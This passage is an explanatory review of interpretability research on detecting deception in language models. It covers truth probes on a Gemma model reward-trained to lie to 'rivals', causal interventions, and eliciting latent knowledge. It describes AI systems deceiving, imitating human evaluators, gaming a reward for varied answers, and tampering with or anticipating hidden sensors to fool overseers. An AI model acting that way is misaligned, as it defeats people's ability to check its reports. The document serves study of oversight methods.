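An AUROC near zero for truth is the same finding as an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer. It also shows that the information is present, since reversing the probe's ranking would put nearly every pair in the right order.

### Training on both kinds of trial

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an openly available model that Jayabahu trained with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A truth probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

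The mixed probe is more than the ally probe with its sign reversed. Let a be the prescribed answer, and let r be 1 for a rival and 0 for an ally. Then

true bit = a + r − 2ar

As in the puzzle with two faces, this formula contains a product, so a linear probe can't calculate it from a and r alone. The activations must already contain the true bit, or something equivalent to the product, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

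The algebra fixes the sum of the two AUROCs, but not which one is high. In Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked the rival trials correctly in earlier layers, and its score collapsed only in the last 20 or so of the model's 42 layers. In two other models, the ally-only probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer. These two models gave every rival the same answer, so they seemed to lie about half the time because the answer was false whenever the bit had the other value. Reports of how often a model lies should therefore give a separate rate for each true value.

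These results suggest that, in general, training data can show that a probe measures one thing rather than another only if the two vary separately in the data. Mixing ally and rival trials separates the true bit from the prescribed answer, and changing the letters separates the true bit from the output symbol. The same applies to VELens, which might infer "yellow" from a banana's outline unless its training pictures include bananas of other colours.

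Even the mixed data doesn't rule out some alternative explanations. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu tried to rule this out with a version where the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But the models tested on this version deceived rivals less reliably, and three attempts to teach it through rewards failed, so the main result still depends on a stated bit.

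The mixed probe also had more training examples than the ally-only probe (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal amounts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The experiments don't establish that the model uses the bit either. Jayabahu pushed the activations along the probes' directions, but the push was the same on every trial, so any effect could be a general bias towards one answer.

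Mixed training is difficult in practice because it requires examples where someone already knows the model is deceiving. An overseer who hasn't yet caught a model lying may have only the equivalent of ally trials.

### Refitting a probe or keeping it frozen

Researchers often compare probe scores between prompts, or between versions of a model. They can train a new probe for each condition or train one probe and keep it frozen. Training a model further can degrade probes on it, so this choice matters when monitoring a model as it changes.

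Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately for each wording, on ally trials only, had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained on ally trials with one reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 wordings.

The gap was largest for one wording. Both the new probe and the frozen probe classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the choice of probe. A researcher who saw only the new probe's score might have concluded that this instruction made the model hide the truth.

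Whether to freeze a probe or train a new one depends on the question. A new probe can show whether information is still recoverable, while a frozen one can show whether it is still in the same form. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe trained on stated bits to inferred bits, its score fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000. If the scores differ, it helps to report both.

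### How far truth probes carry over

A probe that really detects truth should also work on statements about other subjects and in other forms. Some 2025 results are encouraging. Jayabahu cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. The probes then detected strategic deception in new scenarios with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Such probes could be useful even if they partly detect that a scenario is about deception, a possibility Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge.

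Instruction probes raise a similar aliasing problem, because "the model received a deceptive instruction" and "the model lied" are different labels. In Jayabahu's game, with equally many trials under each instruction, they agree at the rate

γ = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave rivals false answers on 11.8% of trials when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. If a model always obeys both instructions, γ is 1, and no amount of data from that experiment can separate the labels. If the labels agree 95% of the time, we can expect them to differ on about 25 of every 500 trials.

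Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes generalized on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so success on all six topics doesn't show that the probes were accurate enough to rely on. Probes trained on simple statements also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or", and the researchers report good results on question answering.

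Negation is a useful test because it separates a statement's truth from whether the city and country in it match, which coincide in affirmative statements. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but the city and country match only in the first. A probe that detected only this match would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

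Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses with negation, and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 38% and 10%. They were roughly equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Bao and colleagues probed their 8B model at about the depth where the shares were equal, which may help explain why their probes carried over on only some topics.

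In Jayabahu's game, by contrast, the ally-only probe worked in earlier layers and reversed in later ones. So no layer is safe for every use of a truth probe. The middle layers did best in both cases, but Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers.

One task used harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probes trained with this question had directions almost perpendicular to those trained without it. The researchers tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so some of these limits may not apply to larger models.

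*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had trained on, and probes trained on one of the five kinds generally worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

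The worst result involved a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expected false statements, the researchers labelled true statements as the lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. We should expect some reversal, because the training labels were the opposite of literal truth. But a probe that had learned only to separate true statements from false ones would have scored close to 0, so this one must have learned something else too.

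Training one probe on all the kinds of data together restored high scores on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of truth. Their results show that a poor transfer score is weak evidence against a general direction. But the joint probe may not have found truth, since the researchers' labels conflict with literal truth on the "dishonest person" data. A direction that matched the labels on both that data and ordinary statements might track whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

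Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost exactly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). If w₁ and w₂ are the directions of two probes, and Σ describes how the test activations vary together, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe that gives w₂ was trained on the same kind of data as the test set and nearly always gets the labels right, so a probe that agrees with it will usually get them right too. The measure helps explain why transfer fails, but training the second probe requires labels from the new domain, and those labels could be used to test the first probe directly.

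### Whose truth the labels record

Even if a probe works on every kind of statement, it may still be unclear whether it detects what is true or what the model has learned is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. People can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. If we train a probe only on facts that the model knows well, the labels will be the same for both properties. This ambiguity is closely related to the difference between a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which reports what the people who check it would believe.

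A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" also has to give one of those answers to every statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and added "neither" as a third answer. Across 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from those for true and false. The usual probes didn't give a direction that transferred reliably, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

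### Looking for truth without labels

People can't label answers when a task is too hard for them to check. *Unsupervised elicitation* is the attempt to get accurate answers from a model without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and looks for a direction along which the two get confident, opposite scores. A truth probe would meet this condition, because if "Yes" is right then "No" is wrong.

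Many other properties also satisfy the CCS condition. For example, if a prompt mentions that a character agrees with a proposed solution to a maths problem, "Yes" agrees with the character and "No" disagrees, so a probe for agreement with the character could satisfy the condition perfectly. Because CCS has no labels to distinguish these properties, it may find whichever one is most prominent in the activations.

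*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods in these conditions. Some were easy-to-hard methods, which learn from labels on simple tasks, such as comparing numbers, and are then applied to harder ones.

Adding a character's agreement to maths problems reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense of the solution usually changed it by less than 2. When used to judge whether political claims were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their correctness.

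Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples. Someone looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 at separating safe from malicious commands. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. But when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, CCS did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

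The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC over 0.8, but they were about as confident about the political statements as they were about the maths.

No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining many probes, or adding some labels from easy tasks, helped in some cases. The researchers tested small and medium-sized models without step-by-step reasoning, and some of their mixtures were artificial, so the exact scores may not carry over to current systems. They could measure these failures only because they had the right answers. Someone using the same methods on a task nobody can check would have no labels to show that a probe had found political leaning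 instead of truth.

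## What changing the activations can prove

To find out whether a model uses an activation, a researcher has to change that activation and leave the rest of the run alone. Changing the input isn't a good test, because it changes every activation that depends on the input. Better labels can show which property a probe detects, but not whether the model uses that property.

### Copying a partial sum

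The Stanford AI Lab explains how to do this with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. It has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds the two. We can test whether L3 holds S1 in these steps:

1. Run the network on [1, 3, 5]. It outputs 9, and L3 should hold 1 + 3 = 4.
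2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. It outputs 15, and L3 should hold 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace L3's activation with the one from step 2.
4. Compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts, which is 9 + 5 = 14.

Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. It works even if nobody knows how L3 encodes the number 9, because the researcher only has to copy the activation.

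An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. If the output stays at 9, L3 seems to have no effect, and if it rises to 15, L3 may hold the whole total. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because L3 could hold either the first number alone (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 5 + 6). Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the prediction. It is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a network can get every sum right by a different method and still have a low IIA. For a yes/no task with equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

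### Matching a whole algorithm

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if matching changes to the two always have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues express this as an equation, which in simplified notation is

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network N, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm A. The function τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. In the example, i copies L3 from the second run and ω(i) sets S1 to 9. On both sides, S1 is then 9, the third number is 5 and the total is 14.

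Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a single unit. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ that turns an activation into a new list of coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs, then apply the inverse of φ to get an activation they can put back into the network.

Distributed alignment search trains the map φ while keeping the network's weights fixed. It adjusts φ, usually a rotation (a linear function), until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. In a network that had learned the puzzle with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues report that they found the algorithm using a rotation but not by searching over individual units.

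### Editing an Othello board

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and others used an intervention to confirm what a probe had found. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board, but never gave it the board itself. They then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but small nonlinear networks did well.

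The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. The input list of moves had not changed, so the edited activations must have caused the new predictions.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a linear probe also works if it looks for a different property. Instead of "black" or "white", it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if it does, and let t be 1 if it is white's turn. Then

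black = m + t − 2mt

As in the secret-bit game, a linear probe can't calculate this product from m and t alone. The early linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for each disc's colour, but the model represented whose disc it was.

The edits show that the model used the board to predict moves, but not that it would use the board for every task. The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested often didn't use it when they learned a new task.

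### The theorem

Success with a nonlinear map raises the question of how much of the work the map is doing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
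- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation at that layer would make the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with some room to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption resembles the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Sutter and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle, though they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice. Their theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

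The adding network shows how the proof works. Since no two inputs share an activation, we can build a map in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. If we assign one coordinate to S1, anyone who knows its value can look up the input and work out S1, even if the network never computed S1.

An interchange intervention combines the S1 coordinate for [4, 5, 6] with the other coordinates for [1, 3, 5]. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can assign it any activation not already assigned to another combination. By the third assumption, enough activations make the network output 14 for each combination to have its own. The map assigns one of these to the combination, so the network outputs 14 and the test counts as a success.

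The map is effectively doing the addition. The same method would also appear to confirm that the network adds the last two numbers first. So a perfect match proves nothing by itself if the map is unrestricted.

### Perfect matches in random networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and tested them on new examples. One task was the matching puzzle, with lists of numbers in place of shapes and faces. With linear maps, they easily found the expected algorithm in the early layers of a trained network but had much less success in the third. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still reached more than 80% in a network with random weights, which hadn't learned the puzzle.

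Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses one variable, the order in which the names appear, to choose between them. Of the four models tested from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps gave a perfect match for random versions of all four. The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they fail its last assumption. The experiments show that a powerful map can create a match even when the model can't do the task.

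In the most informative test, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, each to use a different known algorithm, then tested each network for both algorithms. The task compares three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm starts by checking whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third both match. The other starts by checking whether the second pair matches, and whether the first or third does.

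| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands" first | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Two "ands" first | nonlinear | almost the same for both | almost the same for both |
| "Or" first | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| "Or" first | nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, while nonlinear maps could hardly distinguish it from the wrong one.

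### Whether restrictions solve the problem

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test uninformative.

It makes sense to start with linear maps because a later layer can easily extract information in linear form, and Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has a nonlinear representation. But they point to small recurrent networks that do have one, in which the direction of an activation stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position in a list. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes had a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps were helping to solve the task.

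Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. But they argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which was one of their reasons for preferring a simple algorithm to one with a built-in exception. A map tailored to the tested inputs gives us no reason to expect correct predictions for new ones, so a match explains a network's behaviour only if it also holds for other inputs.

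Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they tested the sentence task with names that weren't in the map's training data, the nonlinear map failed on the random network. It still worked perfectly on the trained network, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

However, this test only compared a trained network with a random one. Comparing two rival algorithms on the same trained network is harder. In the experiment with three pairs, the wrong algorithm got a nearly perfect score even on new examples, because those examples were of the same kind as the training examples. So a researcher has to test the map on inputs that differ from the training examples in a relevant way, such as new names or a price in another currency.

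Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps. That is true of one algorithm for the matching puzzle, which copies the first object instead of comparing it. Its IIA stayed near 50% with 1.28 million training examples. With only 1,000 examples, the map reached an IIA of more than 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them. But Sutter and colleagues often learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, so we can't rely on the difficulty of training to prevent misleading results.

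The reply therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it identifies what a match needs before it counts as evidence. A useful control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the IIA is just as high there, the match probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

### Edits that create unnatural activations

The proof relies on activations that the network never produces by itself, but requiring edited activations to stay close to natural ones wouldn't be enough to block it. In the adding example, the map could choose an activation extremely close to the one for [4, 5, 5], which also gives 14. The trick still works as long as tiny changes to that activation don't affect the answer.

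Unnatural activations are also a problem for ordinary experiments. Suppose all of a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that some swaps of this kind leave the natural region for almost any shape the region could have. They also found that three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, shifted real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

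Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer ignores the unnatural part of the activation, its output will be the same. Other edits can activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to demonstrate this. It has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if their sum is above zero. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B. To turn B into A, they use a common method of editing models: they add the average A activation minus the average B activation.

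| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural A input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would think the first edit had reproduced the circuit's normal way of recognising A.

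As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activations to the nearest point between the natural A activations. The circuit then stops answering A, and they take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. This doesn't follow in their example, because the nearest point is the average of the two A activations. The circuit's total for that average is zero, so the circuit wouldn't answer A there even without an edit. The second edit also fails the check, even though it worked through unit 1, as a natural A input does.

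An unnatural edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the output also depends on a number from elsewhere in the network. The circuit classifies the first edited input as A when this number is below 0.75, but as a new category, C, when it is higher. Without the edit, the circuit never outputs C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

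To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map to produce activations close to the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between natural and edited activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps that produced more natural activations also tended to work better on new categories. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

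Software can at least warn about unusual edits. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, measures how far an edited activation a is from the average natural activation μ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ describes how the natural activations vary together. The library flags an edit if D is above 2. This would be a sensible threshold for a single number, but D grows with the number of values in the activation. A typical natural activation made up of 1,000 normally distributed values has a D of about 32, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance. The library also labels a flagged edit "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score. We would expect a real cause to have a large effect too, so we can't tell from the effect's size whether the edit used a hidden pathway.

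### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute also concerned unnatural activations. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing an activation along one direction can create an illusion, because the change may affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for the property being studied.

For example, suppose an activation is a pair of numbers (a, b). The first number, a, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but it has no effect on the verb. The second number, b, can affect the verb, but it is always 0 on natural inputs. A singular subject therefore gives (−1, 0) and a plural one gives (1, 0).

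If we copy only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal, from the plural run into the singular run, the result is (0, 1). Because b is now 1, the model may write a plural verb. The edit can cause this by combining information that the model doesn't use with a normally inactive pathway, but it will look as if the diagonal represents grammatical number.

According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The definition matters here because the edit proves that the diagonal can control the verb, but not that the model normally chooses its verbs that way. Control may be all that someone who wants to steer the model needs. Grant and colleagues treat the case as another unnatural edit, since b never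 varies on natural inputs. In this example, checking b's normal range would expose the problem.

### When other parts compensate

Researchers often remove an activation, for example by setting it to zero, instead of replacing it with one from another run. Other parts of the network may then make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about the mango. When they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the right name into the answer, other heads partly took over.

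The adding network could have a similar backup. If L2 supplies S1 whenever L3 is switched off, removing L3 will leave the answer at 9, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use L3. Copying in the activation for 9 wouldn't trigger the backup, so the answer would change to 14.

Copying can still give a misleading result if the network stores the same value twice. If L2 and L3 both hold S1 and the network uses their average, copying only L3 gives (4 + 9)/2 + 5 = 11.5. The researcher has to copy both units to get 14. Nobody can test every combination of units in a large network, since even 20 units have more than a million combinations.

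This weakens any test that removes information to check whether the model uses it, including Harding's. If the output changes in the predicted way, that is evidence that the model uses the activation, but if the output doesn't change, the model may still use that activation whenever it is available.

### Used but false

Even a perfect intervention can't show whether a representation is true. Suppose the adding network is used at a shop's till, and a camera misreads a price of 3 as 8. If the first price is 1, L3 will hold 9 instead of 4. Every interchange intervention could still give the predicted result, because the network correctly adds the numbers it receives, but the partial sum is wrong for the actual prices.

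An error inside the network can make this test fail even when the network uses L3 exactly as we supposed. If L3 holds 8 instead of 9 when the first two inputs are 4 and 5, the network will output 14 instead of 15 for [4, 5, 6]. Copying L3 into the run on [1, 3, 5] will then give 13 instead of the predicted 14. A low IIA can therefore mean that a state is inaccurate rather than unused, so it helps to check whether the original runs gave the right answers.

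## Honest reporting and imitation of the evaluator

Checking each property with probes and interventions takes a lot of work. It would be much easier to ask a model what its activations represent and get an honest answer. But to train a model to answer honestly, people have to score its answers, and they can only reward answers that look right to them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. Latent knowledge here means facts that a model's internal state encodes but the person asking can't observe. The report illustrates it with an imaginary vault.

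### The vault and the diamond

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its owners can watch through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

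The video may look good because the diamond is safe. It may also look good because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that gets such a video right has probably worked out what happens in the room, so its activations should encode the theft. (If it could predict the video without tracking the diamond, there would be nothing to report.)

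The proposal adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they might use cases where a weaker AI runs the vault. That AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices.

### Two reporters with the same score

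Training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond in the predictor's internal state and puts its location into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every position in space, for example, the translator searches those positions for the diamond and reports whether it is on the pedestal.

Training could also produce a *human simulator*, a reporter that extracts only the actions and the predicted video from the internal state. It infers what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

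Here are their answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" in four cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it | an empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a fake picture, which tears | an empty pedestal behind a torn picture | no | no | yes |
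| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake video | the diamond | no | yes | no |

Both reporters answer all the training cases correctly, so they have the same training loss. They differ only on the last case, and people can't add that case to the training data with the right label because the fake video would fool them too.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a thief fools them in 10. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training now favours the simulator.

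The direct translator can be wrong about the world. If a thief fools the predictor as well, the translator will report that the diamond is safe, which accurately reflects the predictor's false representation. The human simulator instead reports what the evaluator would believe. Throughout training, the predictor's representation and the evaluator's belief give the same labels, as the truth and the prescribed answer do in the secret-bit game.

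Christiano and colleagues look for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it produces a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that world is. They set this standard because they fear methods that work on today's systems could fail suddenly on much more capable ones. The counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but they don't show how often it would.

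### Better labels and hidden sensors

One way to separate the two reporters is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the case wrong.

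But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. It would then match the operator's labels but still miss any tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

Hidden sensors are another source of better labels. The developers install extra cameras or microphones, don't train the predictor to predict their readings, and show those readings only to the people who write the labels. When the main camera shows a diamond but a hidden one shows an empty pedestal, the label for "Is the diamond there?" will be "no", and a reporter that simulates someone watching only the main camera will be wrong.

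In a later post, the Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample of the same form. The reporter could learn to predict the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then report what a person would conclude from the whole set. This might take little more computation than simulating someone with one camera. The system could notice the sensors or infer where they probably are from the developers' past behaviour. It doesn't need to be certain that a sensor is there, because it can predict what the sensor would show and include that reading anyway. If a more capable AI later fools every sensor, this reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

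A commenter on the post objected that developers control the data. If the vault's AI learned how to act from data developers collected before they installed a sensor, it is unlikely to have learned to deceive that sensor. This is a good reason to keep some sensors for a final test, but a weaker defence of the original proposal, which uses the sensors to write labels and so brings information about them into training. Even a test sensor becomes less independent if developers keep retraining the system until the sensor stops revealing failures.

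More sensors can't help if the tampering fools all of them. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and imitate them. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

### Rewarding answers that vary

As another remedy, developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the video doesn't. In the first and last rows of the table, the camera shows the same thing but the predictor's state differs. The direct translator gives different answers in these two cases, while the human simulator gives the same answer.

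The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed. Suppose the video leaves a person 90% confident that the diamond is safe. The simulator takes one digit from the predictor's activations and answers "no" if the digit is 0 and "yes" otherwise. Its answers now vary with the internal state, and it says "no" about 10% of the time, which matches the person's doubt, but the digit has nothing to do with the diamond. In the training cases, where people have no doubt, the simulator still gives the expected answer.

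Intervening on the digit wouldn't expose this trick. The intervention would sometimes change the answer, so the reporter would pass a test of whether it uses the internal state.

Some prize contest entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only for useful variation in its answers. A second model would reconstruct the predictor's activations from those answers. The location of the diamond might help with this, but a random-looking digit doesn't help much. However, the reporter's answers could become a code that carries information about the activations through claims nobody can check, such as claims about the far side of the moon. Developers could remove obviously irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the observations always leave some facts unsettled.

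The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The winning proposals hadn't necessarily solved the problem, but they had survived the counterexamples published up to then, sometimes because the only remaining counterexample required a more pessimistic assumption about the world.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. The paper describes the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show what directly affects what. The graph contains facts about the world, decisions, and a utility, which is the score that training is meant to maximise. An arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

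Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃, which are the temperature, the rainfall and the wind speed. It also receives a question Q, and its decision D is the answer. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements:

Y → (M₁, M₂, M₃) → D → U

A variable is *observable* for a decision if an arrow goes directly from it to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The station has no sunshine meter, so Y is latent for both the AI and its developers. The developers can check an answer about temperature against M₁ and set the utility U accordingly. They can't do this for answers about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

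Latent knowledge is a problem when the AI can infer a variable better than the people asking about it. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive the same lidar measurements, but only the drone can infer an object's shape from them.

Friedl and colleagues define two properties that a good reporter should have. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses answers with the highest expected score under every distribution, that is, however the variables in the diagram behave. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, and the developers score answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns about the fault will stop repeating the gauge's zero and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is.

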